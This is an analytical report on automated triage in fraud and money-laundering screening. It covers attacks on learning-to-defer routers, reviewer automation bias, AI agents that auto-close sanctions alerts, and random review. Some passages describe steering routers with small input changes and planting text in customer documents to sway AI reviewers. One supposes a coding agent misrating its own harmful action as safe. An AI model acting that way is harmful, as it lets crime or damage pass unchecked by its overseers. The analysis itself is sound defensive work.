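The simulation reveals little about joint blind spots because it covers only crimes that raise an alert. Tong and colleagues removed one of their eight network attacks because it raised none. They also assumed that investigators recognise an attack whenever they open any of its alerts, which excludes reviewers who make mistakes or take bribes. The simulation does not show how long probing takes, because the attacker knows the policy from the start. It also does not account for the delays and questions that honest customers face when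 investigators open a false alert.

In *SAC-AP*, Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022) applied a different learning method to the same game and fraud data, which reduced losses by a further 3 to 21 percent. They left the case of several attackers for later work. These gains come from a game that still assumes perfect investigators.

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system used at Amazon that combines several risk scores to decide which orders to pass and which to send to investigators. The system accounts for fraudsters who adapt and for limits on the number of possible investigations. The paper reports significant performance gains, which is encouraging, but a company's overall results do not show how many frauds went undetected.

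### Attacks on systems that choose the reviewer

In some screening pipelines, software also chooses who decides a case. Researchers call this learning to defer, and Madras and colleagues studied an early example. In a two-stage version, the decision-makers, which may be people or other models, are already trained, and a separate model called the router learns which of them is likely to handle each case best.

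Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* that small changes to a case can mislead the router. One kind of attack tries to send the case to the wrong expert. Another steers it to a particular expert, who might be weak or might be working with the attacker and earning a fee for each case. Brokers in Madagascar apparently had a similar aim, but they achieved it through the IT department.

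In the main test, the system had to sort images into 100 categories. Montreuil and colleagues also trained a router designed to withstand such changes.

| | Standard router | Hardened router |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy when the attack misdirects cases | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy when the attack steers cases to a weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Accuracy collapsed in these attacks because cases went to the wrong experts. The experts' abilities did not change, so testing each expert separately would not have revealed the problem.

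Hardening the router lowers its accuracy on ordinary cases by 5.8 percentage points. If all mistakes are equally harmful, hardening it against misdirection is worthwhile only when attackers have altered more than about 15 percent of cases. Fraud is usually much rarer than that. If attackers had altered one case in 1,000, a mistake on an altered case would have to do nearly 180 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one. That is plausible for a large laundering scheme but not for a small card fraud. In a test on house prices, however, the hardened router did as well as the standard one without an attack and far better with one.

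None of these tests used fraud data or human reviewers. The experts in the image test were simulated, with a 94 percent chance of being right on the categories the researchers assigned them. The attacks also require detailed knowledge of the router to calculate which tiny changes to an image would do the most damage. Someone filling in a customs declaration can change only certain facts and may never find out how the router works. The experiments are good evidence that a router can be a weak point, but they do not show how easily criminals could exploit one.

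Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most work on learning to defer treats each expert's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases change it over time. They propose a router that assigns each case based on the experts' recent performance. This would be easier to use for card fraud than for money laundering, where banks get so little feedback that the router would have few recent results to use.

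## How people review after a machine has given its verdict

Unlike the simulated investigators in the last section, real reviewers miss some attacks even when they open the alert. Triage can affect how many they miss, because it changes how often they see a true case and its verdict shapes what they expect to find in each alert. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied both effects, mostly with students, doctors and airport screeners. None of the experiments described here tested fraud or money-laundering analysts, so applying their results to a bank's alert queue involves some guesswork.

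### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for a target in cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

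| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff had warned all participants that tools would be rare and told them not to start answering "absent" automatically. The warning did not prevent the effect, but the correction key removed most of it. Apparently, many people had noticed the tool but answered too quickly.

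This suggests the effect might matter little in slower work. People in the experiment took less than three seconds per image on average, whereas FinCEN assumes 20 minutes to review a case. But Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that neither giving people a chance to correct their answers nor making them search for longer removed the effect in harder searches.

Chen and Howe cite studies that found the effect in professionals too, both trained radiologists and US airport security officers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 percent of cancers mixed into their normal clinical work, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant effect.

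The rarity of a particular type of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in less than 0.15 percent. A bank's analysts could therefore miss a new laundering method that they had hardly ever seen, even if their queue contained plenty of true cases overall.

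Triage should help here, because crime is more common among flagged cases than unflagged ones. In the bank survey described earlier, about 4 percent of alerts led to a report, which falls between the two lower rates in the table. But crime will become rarer among flagged cases if criminals learn to avoid being flagged. In the earlier payments example, triage flagged 700 criminal payments before the criminals adapted and 100 afterwards. If the queue holds 10,000 payments both times, the criminal share falls from 7 percent to 1 percent.

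Suppose this makes reviewers catch 65 percent of the flagged criminal payments instead of 80 percent. The overall detection rate would then drop from 8 percent to 6.5 percent, a much smaller loss than the fall from 56 to 8 percent that triage had already caused.

The effect is a bigger problem for anyone who checks low-risk verdicts. Before the criminals adapt, about 300 of the 990,000 unflagged payments are criminal, or one in 3,300. This makes them even rarer than the items that players of the baggage game usually missed.

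### Wrong alarms and unflagged cases

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong alarm, or to overlook something because the machine did not flag it. In fraud screening, the first error harms an honest customer and wastes an investigator's time, while the second lets a crime through.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that people reading mammograms with computer prompts miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the prompts are wrong. This may be because marks on the image draw the eye to one place. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, as in an experiment with 27 mammogram readers, and also when the AI had missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained to use AI critically. Sánchez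 treats these results as preliminary because they come from single studies or artificial reading tests.

Some experiments include few cases in which the machine misses something. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed six radiologists 90 chest X-rays with sham AI results. They made 12 of the results wrong, four with missed findings and eight with false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, focused on false alarms, using 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding.

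A study of professional airport screeners gives better evidence on how people handle threats that software has not flagged. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 screeners and analysed results from 99. They examined X-rays of 534 bags, 24 percent of which contained a bomb, gun or knife. Simulated detection software drew a red frame around anything it classified as explosive. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms.

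For one group, the researchers put all the wrong alarms on harmless bags. For the other two, they put some or all of them on bags that had a gun or knife outside the frame. Those two groups' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower. An alert about one suspicious payment might similarly lead a bank analyst to find an innocent explanation for that payment and then check the rest of the account less carefully.

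However, the screeners did well with bombs, finding 90 to 93 percent of them although the software had marked only 75 percent. Even if they confirmed every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60 percent of the bombs the software missed.

Screeners clearly kept looking when there was no alarm, but this is encouraging only for a system in which people look at every bag, because triage removes the chance to check bags that raised no alarm. Huegli and colleagues also point out that screeners could hardly become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms were correct. People might check less carefully behind a machine that was nearly always right. Threats are also much rarer at real airports, and the researchers expect misplaced alarms to do more harm there.

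In an experiment with simulated subway security, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) gave 18 students software that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. In one mode, a form of triage, the software hid the bags it judged safe, so the students rechecked only the ones it flagged. By design, the 90 percent version hid 3 of every 30 dangerous bags, and the 70 percent version hid 9.

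Students using the least reliable software found this mode unacceptable and wanted to check the "safe" bags themselves. Those using the most reliable software rated it above the other two modes on every measure of trust, though with six people per group most of the differences could be due to chance. Zhou did not compare how many threats people found in this mode, but they could not have found any in the bags hidden from them. Their growing confidence came from experience that did not include those bags. TD's branch staff had similarly little reason to feel reassured when the bank told them to stop sending referrals.

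Students who saw every bag did better than the software alone, but their advantage shrank as the software became more reliable. When the software gave simple "danger" or "safe" messages, the students' ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones exceeded the software's by about 70 percent at its lowest reliability and 11 percent at its highest. When the most reliable software gave graded warnings, the students did worse than the software alone.

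People can also rely on a machine too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4, an older AI model, and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. A bank that measures only its software's performance may overestimate or underestimate how well its staff and software perform together.

Long use of a machine may also weaken people's skills. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Because the study only compared results before and after, something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, reviewers could become worse at noticing cases that triage misses, such as the stolen sports car that the Norwegian insurer's staff caught.

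### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows that a machine can reduce human review without more cancers being missed. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists as they read. This cut the reading workload by 44 percent.

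The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next and include cancers that the screening missed (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
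| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, but that range still met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading.

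Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer early can still save a life, but the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

This is strong evidence, and a reason not to assume that automation bias will cancel out a machine's benefits. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. A bank that copied the design would have an analyst look at every payment and a second analyst look at the riskiest ones. The trial supports cutting duplicate reviews, which is a much smaller step than letting cases pass with no human review. Chen and Howe describe laboratory work that may help explain why the cut did so little harm. When one searcher misses a target, a second tends to miss it too.

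Sánchez also describes a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results, which is closer to how a low-risk verdict is handled. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2 percent of cases and met the targets agreed with the US regulator. Patients had no way to make their disease look like the cases it missed.

Tumours don't change in response to the screen either. If an AI gives low scores to a certain kind of tumour, that kind will probably be about as common next year, but launderers who find out that triage gives low scores to a certain kind of payment can start using it.

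In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian data, the newer version of the AI gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, but only 44.5 percent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If offenders could copy the cases that screening had missed, the lower figure would better predict the software's future performance.

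The older version scored 87.1 and 45.0 percent, so the update improved the scores only for cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, which limits how many any software could find. Still, the gap supports the earlier caution about testing a fraud model only on cases that investigators had already caught.

Cancer researchers could make this comparison because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, and doctors then record the cancers. A bank that cut its reviews by 44 percent could measure the hours it saved, but it would have no comparable count of the laundering it missed.

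### Hiding the verdict until after a first judgement

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's output. Sánchez favours this approach for doctors, but presents it as part of a conceptual framework rather than an experimental finding.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD used a version of it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This worked better than ordinary double reading.

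The design has a clear advantage, because the AI could send a case for discussion but could not lead a radiologist to drop a suspicion. However, the study compared three readers with two, so the improvement may have come from the extra reader rather than from hiding the result. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give both groups the same AI and vary only when the radiologists saw its verdict.

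Hiding the verdict is also harder in an alert queue. Even if the bank removes the risk score, the analyst knows that triage flagged the case, because otherwise it would not be there. The bank could mix in unflagged cases so that being in the queue no longer reveals the verdict. If it added 1,000 random payments to 1,000 alerts, 40 of which were real crimes, the share of crimes would fall from 4 to about 2 percent. Triage would then influence the analysts less, but the prevalence effect would be stronger.

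### Inserted test cases and bursts of common targets

Institutions can offset the rarity of true cases by adding known test cases to the queue. Airports already do this with software that adds pictures of weapons and bombs to X-rays of real bags. Together with covert tests, this raises the share of bags that appear to contain a threat to between 2 and 4 percent, according to Huegli and colleagues. In the mixed queue of 2,000 cases above, adding about 180 test cases would raise the share of apparent crimes to 10 percent and increase the number of reviews by 9 percent.

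Chen and Howe tested whether inserting test images could replace double reading in breast screening. Their volunteers, who were not radiologists, searched noisy images for simple shapes. Under double reading, two people searched each image, a third reviewed disagreements, and 4 percent of the images contained a target. Under the alternative, one person searched each image, and the time saved went on test images that always contained a target, which raised the overall share of images with a target to 44 percent. Two people then reviewed possible targets.

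People found more targets with the test images, but they also raised more false alarms. In the first of two experiments, they spent about 23 seconds on an image before deciding it contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. They had mainly become more willing to report a target, and neither experiment gave convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

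That may be too strict a standard for a bank. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 40 crimes, and test cases lead analysts to escalate 34 of the crimes instead of 28, but also 96 harmless cases instead of 48. The bank would catch six more crimes and investigate 48 more harmless cases. This could be worthwhile if the crimes are large, even though the analysts are no better at telling crimes from harmless cases. A bank already struggling with its backlog might not be able to handle the extra work.

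Another method is to vary the mix of cases over time. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 images of luggage, 2 percent of which contained a target. At intervals the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which had a target, and told people whether their answers in these blocks were right. The miss rate for the rare targets then fell to the same level as for the common ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven remedies Wolfe's team tried that helped, and it too increased false alarms.

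In later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer, the blocks also improved people's ability to tell targets from harmless items. But the benefit of a block can fade within a few dozen images, so an institution would have to repeat the blocks often. In the original experiment, the blocks increased the number of images by 40 percent.

The timing of test cases also affects the results. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83 percent of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 72 percent by late morning. A bank that tested its analysts only at the start of the day might misjudge their accuracy.

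Choosing which test cases to insert is harder. In another experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often if other tools appeared frequently. But when the common target was a water bottle, which appeared in 44 percent of images, they were no better at finding a gun that appeared in 1 percent. A bank can build realistic test cases only from schemes it already understands. These cases would probably help analysts recognise those schemes more often, but may not help them much with a method that nobody at the bank has seen.

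## AI agents that decide which alerts people see

The reviewers in those experiments examined cases themselves, even when they had a machine's assessment. In 2026 many banks also use AI agents to do part of this work. These agents are software built on large language models that can carry out a task in several steps, such as searching records, comparing them and writing up the result. A scenario or a name-matching program usually still raises the alert, and the agent then works on it before an analyst does, or instead of one.

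### From case summaries to automatic closure

Nasdaq Verafin, which sells crime-detection software to banks, built one of its first agents for sanctions alerts. A bank's software raises such an alert when a name resembles one on a government list of people and firms that banks may not serve. Most of these alerts are false matches. Hassouneh (2025) explains in *Agentic AI* that the agent collects the evidence, compares details such as dates of birth and locations, and recommends either "Acknowledge" or "Review". It also fills in the analyst's notes. According to Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic Sanctions Analyst*, people keep control of the final decision.

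In June 2026 Nasdaq Verafin (2026) announced that its agents would be able to close alerts they classify as false and pass only the rest to people. The company expected to release this for some agents between July and September, and Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* now presents it as an option. Each bank can choose how much to automate. The company also announced agents for money-laundering and fraud alerts, starting with cash deposits split to avoid reporting and with unusual ACH payments.

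Cross (2026) reports in *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* that a competitor, Castellum.AI, sells an agent called Arbiter that decides alerts without first sending them to an analyst. Castellum.AI's own *Agentic AI* describes the options of closing obvious false alerts or recommending a decision to an analyst.

| What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Gathers records and summarises them | Judge every alert |
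| Recommends a disposition and drafts the reasons | Make the final decision on every alert |
| Closes alerts it judges false | Examine only the alerts it passes on |

In the last row, the agent does a second round of triage on cases that the first round marked as suspicious, and closing a case means rating it low-risk.

Taylor (2026), in *From Automation to Intelligence*, writes that most institutions begin by leaving the final decision to people, but that many later find that automatic decisions on lower-risk cases feel "no different than tuning a traditional monitoring system". Taylor works for Nasdaq Verafin, but the comparison is fair, since raising a threshold also keeps alerts away from people. It is not very reassuring, though, because TD Bank tuned its system for years, nearly always to reduce the number of alerts.

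Automatic closure can still improve detection. In the earlier payments example, reviewers escalated 560 of the 700 flagged criminal payments, or 80 percent. Suppose the bank adds an agent that wrongly closes 5 percent of those 700. Reviewers then receive 665 and, at the same rate, escalate 532. But the agent also closes many false alarms, so reviewers have more time for each case, and criminal payments make up a larger share of their queue. If their escalation rate for criminal payments rises to 90 percent, they escalate about 599. At that rate, they escalate more criminal payments than they did without the agent as long as it passes on at least 89 percent of the 700. A bank that uses the saved time to cut staff should expect a smaller rise in the escalation rate, or none.

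### First National Bank of Omaha

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a US bank with about $35 billion in assets, uses AI in its anti-fraud and anti-money-laundering work. Its fraud analysts used to spend 30 to 35 minutes on a case. The bank's director of fraud management recalled listening to a 20-minute call to find the couple of minutes that mattered.

According to Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation*, FNBO adopted a tool that summarises calls, translates them into English and drafts case notes. Between August and December 2025, its team of four or five investigators handled 42 percent more cases and saved 11 to 13 minutes on each. The tool belongs in the first row of the table because analysts still judge the cases.

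FNBO also uses Nasdaq Verafin's agents for sanctions alerts and enhanced due diligence, a deeper check on high-risk customers. David Dawson, who runs the bank's anti-money-laundering compliance, says investigators had different starting points when they gathered information by hand from several systems. Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* reports that the agents cut the time spent on this work by 50 percent. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, attributes a similar figure to the bank itself.

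The due diligence agent makes recommendations for people to review. It is unclear from the time savings whether FNBO lets the sanctions agent close anything alone, since an agent that only gathered the records could also save half the time.

### What the vendors measured

Vendors' figures for sanctions alerts vary a good deal. Nasdaq Verafin (2025) advertised a cut of more than 80 percent in investigators' workload, based on initial results from a trial version. In June 2026 the company announced a cut of "up to" 90 percent, while Taylor gave more than 75 percent "for some teams". Both phrases describe the more successful customers. A credit union quoted on the company's website reports 50 percent, as does FNBO.

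Castellum.AI claims that Arbiter resolves around 95 percent of alerts without a person and cuts review time by 83 percent. Cross points out that these figures come from the company's own testing, and that an agent may do worse with a bank's older and messier records. If both figures apply to the same alerts, people spend 17 percent of the original review time on the remaining 5 percent of alerts, so each one takes more than three times as long as the original average. That is plausible, since the agent would leave the hard cases to people. Sigma360 (2026), another vendor, advertises an 87 percent cut in investigation time for its due diligence agent.

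These figures measure effort, so a very bad agent could match them. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, 400 of which should be reported, close to the 4 percent in the older bank survey. Two agents each close 95 percent of the alerts.

| | Good agent | Bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed without a person | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Alerts passed to people | 500 | 500 |
| Reportable cases passed to people | 380 | 200 |
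| Reportable cases closed | 20 | 200 |
| Share of closures that were correct | 99.8% | 97.9% |

The bad agent closes half of the reportable cases, yet almost 98 percent of its closures are correct because most alerts are false. The useful measure is the share of reportable cases the agent passes on, which is 95 percent for the good agent and 50 percent for the bad one. Real sanctions matches probably make up less than 4 percent of alerts, which would make the share of correct closures even less informative.

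FNBO's Dawson says that in the bank's quality assurance, the agents identify 100 percent of the cases that need further review. This is encouraging, but its value depends on how many such cases there were. An agent that misses one case in ten would have about a 35 percent chance of catching all of them if there were 10, and almost no chance if there were 100.

If the bank's own staff decided which cases needed review, the test also cannot reveal cases that both staff and software would miss. The Norwegian insurer's test has the same limit.

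Pindrop reports 50 percent higher accuracy for the fraud team's analysts, a figure that is harder to interpret. Accuracy can rise by half only if analysts were previously wrong in at least a third of cases, so the figure may instead mean something like half as many errors.

### What regulators say about automatic closure

US regulators encourage banks to use AI but have not issued specific rules on letting an agent close alerts. In April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes purely rule-based software. It would therefore cover a statistical risk score, but probably not a fixed cash threshold like TD's or an agent that reviews the resulting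 alerts.

The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work. The new guidance is not enforceable and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. FNBO is just above that size, but the guidance does not cover its agents. The agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

FinCEN's proposed rule from the same month would give banks a reason to adopt such tools. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), its director, when considering enforcement action, would weigh among other factors whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme. A 90 percent cut in workload would not by itself demonstrate effectiveness. The fact sheet does not mention automatic closure.

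If a bank's programme were properly designed, FinCEN would also generally take action against the bank only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. An agent's mistake might fit that description more easily than an analyst's, because the agent could repeat it on every similar alert. That is an inference, not FinCEN's stated view. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* says the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued a final version. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

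KPMG (2025) reported that supervisors were asking about false-negative rates (the share of true cases a system misses) and whether banks could explain AI-driven detection. Anonymous sources quoted in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) said regulators were trying to understand banks' use of AI and were not yet prescribing what banks should do. The OCC expects that banks may extend AI agents to "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It also warns that such systems are hard to explain and validate, and that someone could tamper with their data.

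The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been more explicit about its own AI agents than about those used by banks. Its chief executive said in June 2026 that it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, alongside human judgement. According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026), the FCA is also preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering and plans to use generative AI to help triage information from firms. It therefore has the same volume problem as the banks. Its plans do not specify how much human review a bank must keep.

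Cross reports that the EU's AI Act treats most financial risk-scoring as high-risk and will require documentation, independent oversight and traceable decisions from December 2, 2027. This description may be too broad, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority should also issue guidance on how banks document and review AI-generated risk scores, but it had not finished this guidance by September 2026.

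According to Cross, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, encourages banks to use AI in proportion to risk. This general position does not forbid closing alerts automatically or specify which alerts a person must see.

### Text from the customer and reasons from the agent

None of the criminal cases described earlier involved an agent of this kind. Claims about how agents might fail, or do better than older screens, are therefore mostly inferences from those cases and from how agents work.

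A traditional scenario checks a few fields, such as the amount and date of a payment. Criminals can adjust these, as they did by splitting cash deposits, but arguments have no effect on the scenario. An agent may also read invoices, emails, payment descriptions and call summaries, and the person under suspicion may have written or said much of what it reads. Researchers have found real documents containing material meant to sway automated reviewers.

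Ordinary lies may be the more common problem. An agent that compared the coached scam victim's story with her loan papers would have found that they matched. It would do better if it gave more weight to records the customer had not supplied, such as the transfers arriving from other banks in the Revolut case.

A related risk is that a summary of a call may record what the customer said but omit a long pause or a second voice in the background. An analyst who had to listen to all 20 minutes might have noticed these. But analysts with a long queue do not always listen to the whole call, and a translated summary is far better than a recording in a language they do not speak.

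The agent also writes a reason for its recommendation. Hassouneh presents this as an advantage because the notes contain detailed evidence and make each decision easier to defend to a regulator. Good notes also help anyone who later reopens the case. But a fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer who has not checked the evidence, which would make automation bias worse. The explanation may also not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

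TD's investigators closed alerts because the other company's name contained a word such as "jewels", a reason that looks weak when stated plainly. An AI agent could make the same assumption but present it as a well-organised paragraph about trading partners in the same industry. An auditor who checked only whether each file contained a reason would probably rate the agent's file higher.

Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. That is hard for an analyst who opens a file and finds the notes already complete. Some of the 25 minutes that FinCEN allows for explaining a decision not to report is wasted on typing, but during some of it the analyst may notice that the explanation doesn't work.

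### One standard for every alert

According to Taylor, Nasdaq Verafin's agents review every alert against the same criteria. This would be an improvement in some of the earlier cases. An agent can't be bribed with gift cards or get tired by late morning, and a broker couldn't shop around for a lenient one as importers did in Madagascar. But someone could still tamper with its settings, and it could still apply the same criteria inconsistently, because small changes in wording can change a language model's response.

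The drawback of using a single agent is that differences between analysts sometimes protect a bank. Suppose that three of a bank's ten analysts would not recognise a certain laundering method. If the method triggers five alerts and the bank assigns each at random, the chance that all five go to those three analysts is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. A single agent might close all five if it does not recognise the method. If it does, it might pass on all five, which is better than the analysts would usually manage.

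Some banks had different controls from TD's and so turned away launderers whom TD accepted. Nasdaq Verafin says more than 650 institutions use its agents. If many banks relied on the same agent, a method that worked at one would be more likely to work at others. Someone who probed a small credit union could then learn something useful about a much larger bank.

The size of this effect is unknown. Banks can set their own risk thresholds and hold different records, so two copies of an agent may produce different results. Sharing a vendor is not new, since TD started with ready-made scenarios from its supplier. A fix to a shared system can also correct a mistake everywhere at once.

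Nasdaq Verafin also pools data on 850 million counterparties, the people and firms on the other side of its customers' payments, and plans to let its agents use more of it. This data could help a lot when a bank sees only its own part of a scheme, as the banks that questioned the Revolut customer did.

The strongest argument for agents may be that they can read material that people don't have time to read. HSBC's four reviewers had about three minutes per alert. At TD, an agent might have needed only minutes to connect the branch referrals, cash reports and monthly rankings that pointed to David's network. But it would still have needed a manager willing to act, and it could not have reviewed the 92 percent of transactions that never raised an alert.

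### Approval steps outside finance

Some coding agents, which write and run software for their users, screen their own actions in a similar way. They carry out actions classed as low-risk without asking and wait for a person's approval before the rest. This spares users many requests that they would mostly approve without much thought. But if a risky action is wrongly classed as low-risk, nobody reviews it, as with an alert that is wrongly closed.

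A bank can reopen an alert months later and still report the customer, but a database deleted by a coding agent may be gone for good. A coding agent may also be assessing its own conduct rather than someone else's, as a bank's agent does. If the same model chooses an action and rates its risk, a misunderstanding that leads it to choose a harmful action could also lead it to rate that action as safe. Having a separate model rate the risk, or keeping a fixed list of actions that always need approval, would make the two errors less likely to coincide.

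## Ways to check low-risk verdicts

Most low-risk verdicts leave a record, so an institution can check later whether they were right. Mistakes are hard to find because there may be millions of verdicts, nearly all correct. Several kinds of check exist, and each is much better at finding some mistakes than others.

### Random review and its arithmetic

The simplest check is to select passed cases at random and have people examine them as carefully as they would an alert. Triage does not influence the selection, so the sample can reveal a type of crime that no scenario covers. An attacker also cannot predict which cases people will examine, as in the inspection game.

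Suppose that triage passes a million payments in a month, and that analysts examine 3,000 of them at random without finding a crime. If a share *p* of the passed payments were criminal, the chance of this happening would be:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so that is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. Dividing three by the sample size gives almost the same answer. Even an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 missed crimes in a million payments.

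The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every crime they see. If they notice only 80 percent, the bound rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 percent, or 1,250 payments. Analysts may notice even fewer, since people in experiments missed more targets when nearly everything they saw was harmless.

Suppose a laundering group has learned what triage passes and hides ten payments among the million. Each has a 0.3 percent chance of being sampled, so the chance of catching at least one in the sample is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, analysts would have to examine about 259,000 payments. At the 20 minutes per case that FinCEN assumes, this would take about 86,000 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the sample of 3,000. If the group sends ten payments every month and the bank keeps sampling, the chance of drawing at least one within a year rises to about 30 percent.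 An analyst would still have to notice something wrong with it.

Random review is therefore good at measuring common errors but bad at finding rare, targeted abuse. A coding fault at TD labelled about 7 percent of outgoing international wires as domestic. A random sample of 100 wires would almost certainly have revealed it, provided the reviewers checked the labels. Random review should also be good at finding a mistake that an AI agent repeats across many alerts. But a clean sample is evidence only about the version of the agent that closed those alerts, so the bank would need a new sample after each significant update.

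### What random tax audits missed

The IRS, the US tax authority, audits randomly chosen taxpayers to estimate how much income goes unreported. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The auditors were good at finding simple, common evasion, such as undeclared self-employment income and overstated deductions. They found that 4 percent of income was unreported, but the official estimate, which corrects for what auditors miss, is 11 percent.

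By that estimate, the auditors found little more than a third of the unreported income. If the bank's analysts had the same detection rate, the upper bound in the example would be about 0.275 percent, or 2,750 payments.

The auditors were worst at detecting evasion by the richest people. They found less than 1 percent of income unreported among the top 0.01 percent of earners. But the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution* reports that an IRS campaign against offshore evasion, begun in 2008, led tens of thousands of taxpayers to disclose hidden assets. The very rich were heavily over-represented among those taxpayers. Guyton and colleagues found that random audits had rarely detected offshore evasion even when the person under audit was engaged in it.

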